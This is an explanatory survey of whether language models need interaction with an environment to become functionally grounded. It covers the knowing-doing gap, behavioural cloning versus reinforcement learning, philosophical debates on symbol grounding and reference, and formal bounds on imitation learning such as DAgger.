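# Functional grounding of language models: is interaction with an environment needed for words to guide action?

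## What functional grounding means and how language models are trained to act

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model is functionally grounded in an environment when its processing of words fits the way the environment behaves, well enough for the words to be useful in predicting and controlling what happens there. An environment here is anything physical or simulated that takes an agent's action and returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, such as a kitchen, an online shop or a game made entirely of sentences. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, and argued for achieving functional grounding by having the model act in the environment and learn from the results.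 Researchers still disagree about whether acting is necessary or whether a model can become grounded through text and recordings of experts instead.

### Describing a task and doing it

Developers begin with next-word training. They take a very large body of text and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ so that, at each position, the token that actually follows becomes more probable. Written out, they maximise

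$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Romac (2026), in *Grounding LLMs as Autotelic Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes language models trained on text as passive learners. People wrote the text, and the model's outputs during training don't change what comes next in it.

Such a model learns a lot about how people describe actions, but it may still act badly. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with a game of buttons. Each button gives rewards at an unknown average rate, and the player has fifty presses to collect as much as possible. A standard strategy is to score every button, with high scores for those that have rewarded the player well or have seldom been tried, and press the one with the highest score. The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, an open model from 2024, to write out this strategy, compute the scores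 and act on them. Its written calculation identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. Even when the calculation was right, the model pressed the best button among those it had already tried 58 per cent of the time, and the button its calculation favoured only 21 per cent of the time. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

The size of the gap varies a lot between models. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, measures how often a model judges the situation correctly but acts wrongly, and subtracts how often it judges wrongly but acts correctly. On tasks that always require a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for one version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for a version that reasons in writing before answering.

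Carta and colleagues give three reasons why next-word training may not be enough for functional grounding. Its objective does not directly favour solving problems in an environment. The model also cannot intervene, meaning choose an action to see what it causes, and it does not learn from data produced by its own interaction. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they concern the training, and showing that the trained model lacks an ability takes separate evidence.

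### Three senses of grounding

The word "grounding" comes from the symbol grounding problem, Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols inside a system can mean something without an outside interpreter. Carta and colleagues distinguish functional grounding from two established senses of the word. Direct grounding links an elementary word to perception, as when a system learns which patterns in an image go with "ball". Grounding transfer gives further words meaning through words that already have such a link. A post on Harnad's blog, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, suggests that a dictionary may need as few as 1,000 directly grounded words, with definitions supplying the rest. Functional grounding concerns how processing symbols can "model, predict and control external physical and social processes".

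BabyAI-Text, an environment built by Carta and colleagues, is a grid of rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent reads sentences instead of seeing the grid, and it answers with one of six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop or toggle. For example, the goal might be to go to the green ball, and the prompt might contain the sentence "You see a green ball 3 steps forward".

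To guide the agent's actions, "steps" and "forward" need more than their dictionary meanings. "Steps" has to be a count that falls by one each time the agent moves towards the ball, and "forward" has to mean the direction the agent currently faces. The description therefore changes when the agent turns. In one of the team's test prompts, a ball two steps forward becomes a ball two steps left after the agent turns right. Because "1 step forward" means directly in front, the agent needs two moves to reach a ball three steps forward, and a third would run into it.

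None of this follows from English alone, and another environment could attach different consequences to the same words. Carta and colleagues tried one in which "turn left" rotates the agent to the right and "turn right" rotates it to the left. Their model did worse at the very start of training and then learned about as fast as in the normal version. A model can therefore be functionally grounded in one environment but not in another with the same vocabulary, so asking whether it is grounded only makes sense for a specific environment.

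That environment may be purely textual. Romac counts an agent as embodied if it can perceive and act upon an external environment in any modality. Using a textual environment isolates the functional question but limits what the results show. In BabyAI-Text, a program has already turned the room into sentences with exact distances, so success there is not evidence that a model could find the ball in a camera image.

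In the thesis, Romac also uses "grounded" more narrowly, only for internal representations shaped by interaction with an environment, and adds that functional grounding "demands exploration". Under a strict reading, a model that learned everything from recordings would be ungrounded however well it acted, which would settle in advance whether interaction is needed. The 2023 definition suits an empirical question better because it describes a result, fit with the environment's dynamics, and leaves open how a model achieves it.

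### The agent loop

At each step $t$, an agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and a numerical reward $r_{t+1}$. In the green ball example, the agent observes "3 steps forward" and chooses to go forward, and the environment returns "2 steps forward" and a reward of zero. The record of a whole attempt is called a trajectory, or a rollout when a model produced it.

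In BabyAI-Text, the reward is zero until the agent completes the task. It then equals $1 - 0.9\,N/H$, where $N$ is the number of steps the agent took and $H$ is the maximum allowed. An agent that finishes in half the allowed steps receives 0.55, and one that finishes on the last step receives 0.1.

The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid h_t, g)$: the probability of action $a$ given the goal $g$ and the history $h_t$ of what the agent has observed and done. A language model can serve as a policy with little alteration. Carta and colleagues put the six commands, the goal, the last three observations and the last two actions into a prompt. They then compute how probable each command is as a continuation. For a command that consists of the tokens $w_1,\dots,w_k$, this is

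$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} p_\theta(w_j \mid \text{prompt}, w_1,\dots,w_{j-1}),$$

and rescaling the six results so that they add up to one gives the policy. Schmied and colleagues instead let the model write some reasoning first and extract the chosen action from its text.

A language model can also take the role of the environment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that make a model compute the reward or the next state. When it computes the next state, it works as a world model, which predicts what follows from an action in a given state.

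### Two ways to train a policy

Behavioural cloning starts from a set $D$ of recorded trajectories, usually an expert's. It is a kind of supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a model to reproduce given outputs. The trainer maximises the summed log-probability of the expert's actions $a_t^{*}$:

$$J_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = \sum_{\tau \in D} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{*} \mid h_t, g).$$

If the expert went forward after reading "3 steps forward", training makes "go forward" more probable after that prompt. The observation that followed is used only as part of the next prompt. The sum has no term for predicting that observation or what would have happened if the expert had turned left.

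Online reinforcement learning (RL) has the model act, collects the rewards and updates the model so that rewarded actions become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward over the model's own trajectories:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}\Big].$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The important part of the formula is the subscript. The trajectories come from the model in the state it is in at that moment (on-policy data), so the data change as the model changes. Leaving the discount aside, a basic method climbs this objective by following the gradient

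$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g)\Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the total one would have expected. An action that led to more than expected becomes more probable; an action that led to less becomes less so. The same log-probability sits at the core of both methods. Cloning applies it to the expert's actions, all with equal weight. RL applies it to the model's own actions and weights them by how things turned out. Carta and colleagues and Schmied and colleagues both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a variant that restrains how far a single update moves the policy.

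In an environment like BabyAI-Text, an RL agent that never reaches the ball gets only zero rewards, which give it no information about which way to go. Cloning avoids this problem but needs an expert and, as Romac points out, records diverse enough to cover the situations the agent will meet. With both, cloning can work very well. When Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma2 model on 32,000 recorded runs of the standard button strategy, the model did about as well as the strategy itself. RL on the model's own games also improved its play. A knowing-doing gap in a model that hasn't been trained for the task is therefore weak evidence that closing the gap requires learning by acting.

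### Reference, representation and action

When people ask whether a model "understands" the sentence about the green ball, they may have any of three questions in mind:

- Do the words refer? That is, are the model's representations about that ball, or only about other words?
- Does the model represent the environment's structure, for instance the distance to the ball and the way a move changes it?
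- Can the model act on what it represents?

Functional grounding covers representation and action. A separate debate concerns referential grounding, the connection that makes a representation about a particular thing or property in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, reduces this debate to the question of how the word "cat" connects to actual cats, and says it has lasted three decades. Success rates will not settle it, because even if an agent walked to the green ball every time, philosophers could still disagree about whether its word "ball" refers to anything.

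In experiments, a language model can represent its environment correctly and still act against that information. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the model gpt-oss-20b in a text gridworld with a key, a locked door and a goal. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Before the model began to reason, the probes were 100 per cent accurate at detecting whether the agent held the key, in states they had not been trained on. The probes placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5 per cent of the time, but on the exact cell only 34.8 per cent of the time. Yet in three failures the researchers describe, the model correctly answered in a separate query that a direction was blocked, and still moved that way.

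These three cases are illustrations and don't show how often this happens, but a broader count in the same work supports the same conclusion. Okcu and colleagues tracked which action the model favoured as it reasoned and found 161 switches from an optimal action to a worse one. In 66 of them, all six facts that the model reported about its current situation stayed correct throughout.

A system can also act well without representing much. For example, a rule that outputs "go forward" whenever "green ball" and "forward" occur in the same sentence makes the right first move when the ball is three steps away, even though nothing in the rule corresponds to distance. The rule fails when the ball is one step away and the goal is to pick it up, so only a test that varies the distance would expose the problem.

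A tester cannot tell from a low score what an agent lacks. In the benchmark *STOCKTAKE* (2026), agents restock an inventory for 26 simulated weeks and must infer six hidden factors from noisy weekly signs. *STOCKTAKE* compares each agent with a calculation that works under the same uncertainty about those factors. If it used an all-knowing planner instead, a single shortfall would combine the agent's ignorance of the situation with its failure to act on what it had correctly inferred.

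### What interaction can supply

"Interaction" needs similar care, because letting a model act gives it at least four things, and a trainer can supply some of them separately.

One is a record of what each action led to in a given situation. Such records can come from actions the learner did not take. Romac describes an earlier model, Jack of All Trades, that imitated expert recordings and also learned to predict the next observation in them. Adding this prediction improved its performance on the tasks.

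Acting also exposes the learner to its own mistakes. An expert walking to the green ball does not turn away from it, so records of flawless walks contain no example of how to recover when a learner turns the wrong way.

Reward specifies which outcomes count as success. A model can also learn from reward without new interaction with an environment, since offline reinforcement learning (RL) uses previously collected trajectories that include rewards.

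Finally, an agent can experiment by choosing an action to find out what it does. An agent that does not know what "toggle" is for can try it in front of a door. In the button game, making the agent try every button at the start brought a larger improvement than any other change the researchers made to exploration, and Gemma2 27B then came close to the standard strategy. Experiments do not require reward. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) describes an agent that explores a new environment, such as a shopping website, before any user gives it a task. A language model summarises what the actions did, and the summary goes into the prompt for later tasks.

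| Arrangement | Records of consequences | Learner's own mistakes | Reward | Freedom to experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning an expert | In the prompt, never as a target | No | No | No |
| Cloning plus predicting the next observation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Offline RL on someone else's recordings | Yes, mainly through later rewards | No | Yes | No |
| Online RL | Yes, mainly through later rewards | Yes | Yes | Partly, through chance variation in actions |
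| Exploring before any task | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Cloning an expert and online RL differ in every column. If an experiment compares only those two and RL performs better, the advantage can be credited only to the whole combination of differences. Further experiments that add or remove one ingredient at a time are needed to find out which one caused the improvement.

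## Philosophical arguments about whether text alone can give words meaning

Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a system that learns from text alone cannot have meaningful words. If they are right, no experiment is required to find out whether language models need something more. They disagree about what text leaves out, which might be perception, a body or speakers' intentions. Most are concerned with reference, and only some of their premises bear on whether a model can use words to act.

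### The dictionary, the octopus and the need for experience

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry explains one unknown string of characters by means of others, so the learner goes round and round without reaching anything the characters stand for. For someone who already speaks another language, the task is only very hard. People have deciphered ancient scripts, but they could draw on a first language and on their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone without a first language, and that a computer program which manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in that position. The argument has three steps:

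1. The program has access only to symbols and to rules that combine them by shape.
2. Relating meaningless symbols to one another does not make any of them meaningful.
3. The program's symbols therefore have only the meaning that people read into them.

Harnad proposes grounding words in the senses. The system first needs "iconic representations", which copy the shape an object casts on a sensory surface. By laying one copy over another, it can judge how alike two horses look. Recognising something as a horse takes more, because the possible shapes are endless and blend into those of mules and donkeys. The system must also learn "categorical representations", which keep only the features that distinguish horses from whatever it might confuse them with. A name attached to such a representation is directly grounded, and other words can then get their meaning from grounded ones through grounding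 transfer. For instance, once the system can pick out horses and stripes, it can learn what a zebra is from a sentence describing it as a horse with stripes.

In this hybrid design, a neural network learns the features and a symbol system combines the names. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that Harnad divides the work this way because he thinks a network alone can link names to objects but cannot compose them. Text-only language models show the opposite pattern, since they are neural networks that compose sentences fluently but lack the sensory link between names and objects.

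Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that Harnad's solution only moves the problem. Linking the word "horse" to a stored visual feature connects two representations inside the same system, but doesn't explain what makes the visual feature about horses. Even if Harnad is right, his solution requires only perception. A program could in principle learn such features from labelled photographs without moving anything.

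Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, set out their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Language models learn from linguistic form alone, the observable marks of language.
2. Meaning is the relation between those marks and what speakers intend to communicate.
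3. No learner can recover that relation from the marks alone.
4. Language models therefore cannot grasp meaning.

Their best-known illustration is the octopus test. Two English speakers on neighbouring desert islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and works out the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has no contact with coconuts or trees, only with signals, so its messages about these things seem to have only the meaning that the castaways read into them.

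Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail when someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and that a superintelligent octopus should do better still. This prediction matters more for functional grounding than the conclusion about meaning does, because it concerns what the learner can do. But plausible answers are only partial evidence of that ability. Instructions that sound right may not produce a working catapult, and a model can work out the right action and then take another, as Schmied and colleagues found with their button game.

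The claim that nobody can recover meaning from form is also open to doubt. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the form of language partly mirrors the world. "Veni, vidi, vici" gives the events in the order they happened, and which words occur together reflects the structure of what speakers describe. The claim also depends on how meaning is defined. Millière and Buckner relate the argument to an older distinction between what a speaker intends on one occasion and the standing meaning of the words. A learner might miss the castaways' intentions and still learn the standing meaning of "coconut". Potts, Icard and colleagues reviewed the question in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They found it far from obvious that foundation models could ever understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not.

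*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk et al., 2020) argues that understanding language takes more than perception. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, summarise its position as saying that understanding language requires several senses and a body, though the body can be virtual. On this view, words get their meaning from the rules and constraints of an environment, and only an agent in an environment can connect words to them. BabyAI-Text would satisfy half of these requirements, because its agent experiences the consequences of its moves but has only one "sense", which delivers English sentences.

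One reply is that people talk meaningfully about things they have never experienced. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of enriched uranium, which most people know only from what others have said or written. But these people have experienced many other things, and Harnad's decipherers also relied on other experience. The example shows that not every word needs direct experience, but it leaves open whether a system with no direct experience at all could use words meaningfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models differ from people in completely lacking direct contact with the world.

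### What a learner can recover from assertions

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller asked whether a system that reads only source code could learn what the programs do. One reply is that code contains tests. A programmer who writes `x = 3; assert x == 3` expects the assertion to pass, so the text provides some information about what the symbols mean. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized this exchange mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*.

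They write $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L$ for the value that an expression $e$ has in language $L$ when it occurs in the surrounding text $\kappa$. The learner may consult an "assertion oracle", which answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

$$\aleph_L(e,e'\mid\kappa)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } [\![e\mid\kappa]\!]_L=[\![e'\mid\kappa]\!]_L\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

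After finitely many questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A separate program, which cannot consult the oracle, must then use two representations to determine, without error, whether the expressions are equal in any given context where both are valid. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the language's meaning.

They prove that a learner can do it whenever each expression has the same value everywhere it is valid, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through every possible string in a fixed order, asking the oracle whether the expression equals each one, until it finds a match. The search always ends because the expression equals itself. The position of the first match becomes the expression's representation, so "2+6" and "8" get the same number.

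The impossibility result concerns expressions whose value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that are identical except for a hidden constant $m$, which is a whole number or infinity. Each program contains a number $n$ and defines a function, `leq()`, that returns whether $n < m$. If $m$ is infinite, `leq()` always returns `True`. Suppose $m$ is infinite and the largest $n$ the learner asks about is 1,000. The learner would get the same answers if $m$ were 1,001, so it produces the same representations in both cases. But with $m = 1{,}001$, `leq()` returns `False` at $n = 1{,}001$, so those representations cannot be right for both languages. The same argument applies however many questions the learner asks.

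The result assumes that the learner must never err, even on arbitrarily large numbers. Merrill and colleagues note that if $n$ has an upper limit, the learner can find $m$ by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for a limit of a million. The result also assumes that values depend only on the surrounding text, whereas the truth of "that dog is asleep" depends on the dog. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder to learn than code, but say they "do not prove anything about natural languages".

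The proof works because the evidence is finite, and acting would not change that. A learner that could run these programs would see `True` or `False` after each run, the same information the oracle gives, so it still could not work out the hidden constant. The oracle already lets the learner choose its own questions, as an experimenter would, whereas a real body of text contains only the assertions that people happened to write. The theorem is therefore a poor reason for thinking that a model has to act in an environment. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite later work by Merrill and others (2024) as evidence that language models can learn which sentences entail which others just from how sentences occur together.

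### From relations among words to reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) disagree with Harnad and argue that meaning lies in the relations among representations. On this kind of view, understanding "larger" mostly means knowing what follows from it, for example that if a box is larger than a ball and the ball is larger than a key, the box is larger than the key. Text is full of such relations. If they make up meaning, and a model's internal vectors reproduce them, the model has meaning without any link to actual boxes or balls.

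Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for words such as "and", whose meaning the valid inferences arguably exhaust. For words that stand for things they think it fails, because relations among representations never lead out to the things themselves. They distinguish five uses of "grounding" in order to show what is missing:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to what it is about, such as "Paris" to the city.
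- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as "football" to the look of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to agree on what they are talking about, for instance by asking each other to rephrase.
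- Epistemic grounding connects words to stored information, as when a medical program looks up symptoms in its database.

The list of kinds of grounding in Coelho Mollo and Millière does not include functional grounding. All the kinds on it except referential grounding either connect representations with other representations or assume that the speakers' words already mean something, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the problem is about reference. Cojocariu agrees but holds that they have not solved it.

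Their solution borrows from theories of how brain states represent things:

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about it and exists because carrying that information was useful.
2. Text carries information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote it.
3. When developers train a model on human judgments of accuracy, they select internal states that help it give true answers.
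4. Some internal states of such models therefore refer, and so do the outputs they help to produce.

The usefulness requirement is meant to make error possible. Evolution selected cells in the visual cortex for detecting edges, so they make an error when they respond to an edge that is only an optical illusion. Smoke carries information about fire, but it cannot be wrong because it has no function to fail at. By the same reasoning, a model's internal state can misrepresent the world only if training selected that state to track the world. Ordinary next-word training selects for predicting text, so the argument relies mainly on training with human feedback.

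Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that works from pairs of answers. Judges read two answers to a prompt $x$ and mark the more truthful one, $y^+$, and the less truthful one, $y^-$. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

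where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. The effect is to make truthful answers more probable relative to untruthful ones. Everything in the formula is text or a probability. The world comes in only through the judges, when they decide which answer counts as $y^+$.

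That is also where the argument is weakest. In the example, judges rank answers solely by how true they are, but real judges can only reward what they believe or find convincing. To that extent, training selects states that track the judges' opinions. The argument works best where judges can check the facts.

Other critics doubt the theory itself. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière answer Grindrod (2024), who found it odd that a marginal last stage of training should make the difference between referring and not referring. They reply that reference has little to do with how impressive a system is, and that many simple organisms have states that refer. In a comment on their later blog post, Wojciech Kryszak raised the related worry that engineers also tune industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. The theory might therefore imply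 that controllers refer too. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept a weak requirement for reference more easily than most, since they deny that reference implies understanding or a mind. But a weaker requirement also makes it less informative to say that a model's words refer.

More tentatively, they argue that next-word training may sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. They expect this only in limited domains such as board games, and cite a model trained on Othello moves.

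They conclude from the same theory that a body is not necessary for reference, because text and feedback can already meet the conditions. A body is not sufficient either. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps for a robot to carry out, but nobody trains the model on whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's movements add nothing to what the model's words refer to. The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), still claims that models can refer "even without multimodality or embodiment".

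The case is different when the robot's actions are part of training. In a blog post that shares its title with the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of movement together. Training selects some of these models' internal states because they help to choose actions that turn out well. Action therefore plays a role, but the model doesn't have to act itself. In behavioural cloning, the trainer selects states for matching an expert's moves, so the connection to success depends on the expert, much as the connection to truth depends on the judges.

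### Borrowed reference and interaction without a body

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that the models' apparent grasp of meaning is borrowed from people. Language models have access to the world only through what people have written, and people had already grounded that content. They conclude that the models "circumvent" the symbol grounding problem and do not solve it.

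They build this into a formal comparison. Let $h$ be someone's situation, including what they know and want to find out. $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of propositions that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable human content, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set that a user reads off the model's answer. The answer is sound if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h)\subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

and any proposition outside the human set is a hallucination. Ambiguous prompts make soundness harder to guarantee. If one person asking about Paris means the French city and another means Paris, Texas, and both type the same words, only propositions that belong to both human sets are safe for the model to assert.

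Coelho Mollo and Millière would accept nearly all of this description. They agree that models are connected to the world through people, but think this indirect connection still counts, as it does for someone who has only read about uranium. So the disagreement is partly about whether "solving" the problem means that a model's words refer to things or that the model has connected them to the world itself.

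The comparison with human content is a poor standard for an agent, because a true proposition counts as a hallucination if human sources don't support it, while a false one that they support does not. The formal scheme has an arrow for direct experience from people to the world, but none from the model. An agent in BabyAI-Text, however, receives new observations after each move. Whether its next move is right depends on where the ball is, which no human author has written down.

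Ma and Narayanan separate interaction from having a body. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text so well without it. They argue that the other three require an environment with consistent rules of its own, but that this environment can be digital. They imagine a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and earns a set amount of money by selling code fixes or small programs. A human helper carries out its instructions but contributes no ideas.

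Ma and Narayanan's case that interaction is needed to understand causes is weaker. They say that a program that only manipulates symbols could not generalise beyond its training, and they point to models that performed better once they could use tools and see the results. This is evidence that interaction helps, but it does not show that those models couldn't have learned the same from records of someone else's actions. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

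In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) asks what a model inherits from human language. Rhee starts from Mandelkern and Linzen's (2024) argument that a model's training text consists of words with a history of use. "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers and writers connects the word to the man, and a model that learns from their texts joins the chain. Rhee thinks this is right but incomplete, because the chain does not explain how a model can treat "Paris" as the French city in one conversation and the Texan one in another.

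Rhee explains reference through a "referential profile", the whole pattern of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections through which speakers settle on what they are discussing. People leave traces of these profiles in text, and training turns the traces into relations among numbers. Researchers have found features inside models that respond to particular entities, which Rhee treats as indirect evidence. The resulting reference would be derivative, and Rhee does not claim that models refer as people do. This account makes reference easier to test, since a speaker shows it by drawing distinctions, accepting corrections and carrying on the conversation. But these tests only cover using words well with other speakers, so a model could pass them and still fail to act on the words correctly, for example by walking into the ball.

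### Referring and acting well

A model can refer to things without acting on them successfully, and the reverse is also possible. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, a model that often gets the facts wrong can still refer, as long as training selected its internal states for tracking those facts. Such a model could represent the green ball but fail to reach it.

One of their own thought experiments describes the reverse case. Suppose someone fills a new network with random numbers and, by chance, every number matches those of a fully trained model. The duplicate has no training history, so on their theory nothing inside it refers to anything. Yet it assigns every action the same probability as the original, so in BabyAI-Text the two would find the green ball equally often. If functional grounding means fitting the environment's dynamics, the duplicate is as well grounded as the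 original.

The philosophical arguments that interaction is necessary for acting well rest on factual premises. Bender and Koller predict that a learner without experience of coconuts cannot explain how to build a working catapult, and Ma and Narayanan claim that a model that has never acted cannot generalise to new causes and effects. Researchers can test both claims by experiment.

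## Formal results on learning from demonstrations and from one's own actions

Theorists can derive some limits of behavioural cloning without training a model. They ask how well a learner could do by copying an expert as closely as the recorded demonstrations allow, and whether acting for itself would help it do better. The answers depend on their assumptions, above all on whether the learner sees everything that guided the expert.

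### How small errors add up

A clone that has learned to walk to the green ball might pick a different action from the expert's 1 per cent of the time in situations the expert meets. One wrong turn can take the clone into situations the expert doesn't meet, where its error rate may be much higher. Over a walk of 50 steps, it may therefore average more than the half a mistake that a constant 1 per cent error rate would give.

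Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much damage this can do. Let $T$ be the number of steps in an attempt, which researchers call the horizon. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the clone departs from the expert at step $t$ in a situation the expert would reach, and let $e$ be the average of these probabilities. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. A short version of the argument has three steps:

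1. Until its first departure, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a situation the expert would reach. The chance that the first departure comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$.
2. A departure at step $t$ can spoil that step and every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ steps at a cost of at most 1 each.
3. Adding up over all steps gives

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\;=\;T^2 e.$$

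With $e=0.01$ and $T=50$, the bound is 25, or half of all the steps. This worst-case bound is rather loose. A clone that has the same 1 per cent chance of a first mistake at every step, and gets everything wrong after that, makes about 10.9 mistakes on average.

The growth with the square of the horizon is real, though. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen. A program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has to rely on its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

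$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e}+\frac12.$$

This formula follows if each slip makes all later answers wrong until another slip makes them right again. Even with that chance of recovery, the program makes 9.4 mistakes in 50 steps.

| With $e=0.01$ | Mistakes in 50 steps | Mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake has no effect on later steps | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kääriäinen's example | 9.4 | 28.7 |
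| The clone never recovers | 10.9 | 37.2 |
| Upper bound, $T^2e$ | 25 | 100 |

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing situations:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
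5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in a final check.

This helps because the learner's extra cost is at most $uTe'$, where $e'$ is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound follows from replacing the learner with the expert one step at a time, starting from the last step of an attempt. Each replacement changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most $u$.

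In BabyAI-Text, a wrong turn wastes two moves, the turn itself and the turn back. With $u=2$, $e'=0.01$ and $T=50$, the learner wastes one move on average. If a mistake cannot be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage over cloning disappears. The error rate may also be higher than before, because one policy must handle a wider range of situations. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, DAgger produces a policy whose error rate is close to the lowest any single available policy could achieve on all the collected situations.

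They tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race on a track without barriers, a human expert showed the learner how to steer. More laps by the expert did not reduce the clone's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle, a position missing from its data. Learners that had met this position during training learned to get free.

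DAgger uses interaction only to expose the learner to its own mistakes and to consult an expert about them. It involves no reward or experimentation. Developers of language models use a similar method, on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model takes the expert's place.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Ross and Bagnell take the clone's error per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask how large the error will be after training on $n$ recorded attempts, and reach a much more favourable result for cloning. They show that the number of recordings a clone needs does not grow with the horizon under four conditions:

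- Training maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, as the objective $J_{\text{BC}}$ does.
- The set of policies $\Pi$ from which training selects contains the expert's own policy.
- The same parameters serve at every step, so a longer task doesn't require a more complex policy.
- The total reward of an attempt lies between 0 and a fixed number $R$, however long the attempt is.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the clone's shortfall in expected reward is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

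$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. Suppose that there are 1,000 candidate policies, that the maximum reward is 1 and that the trainer has 1,000 recordings. With 95 per cent probability, the clone falls short of the expert by at most 0.085. The horizon $T$ does not occur in the formula, so the figure is the same for 50 steps and for 500.

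The proof compares whole attempts instead of single steps. The probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in an attempt is the same whether one follows the clone's path or the expert's, because the two paths are identical up to the first disagreement. A clone that rarely disagrees with the expert anywhere along the expert's path therefore rarely leaves it. Foster and colleagues show that training on log-probability makes this whole-attempt error shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

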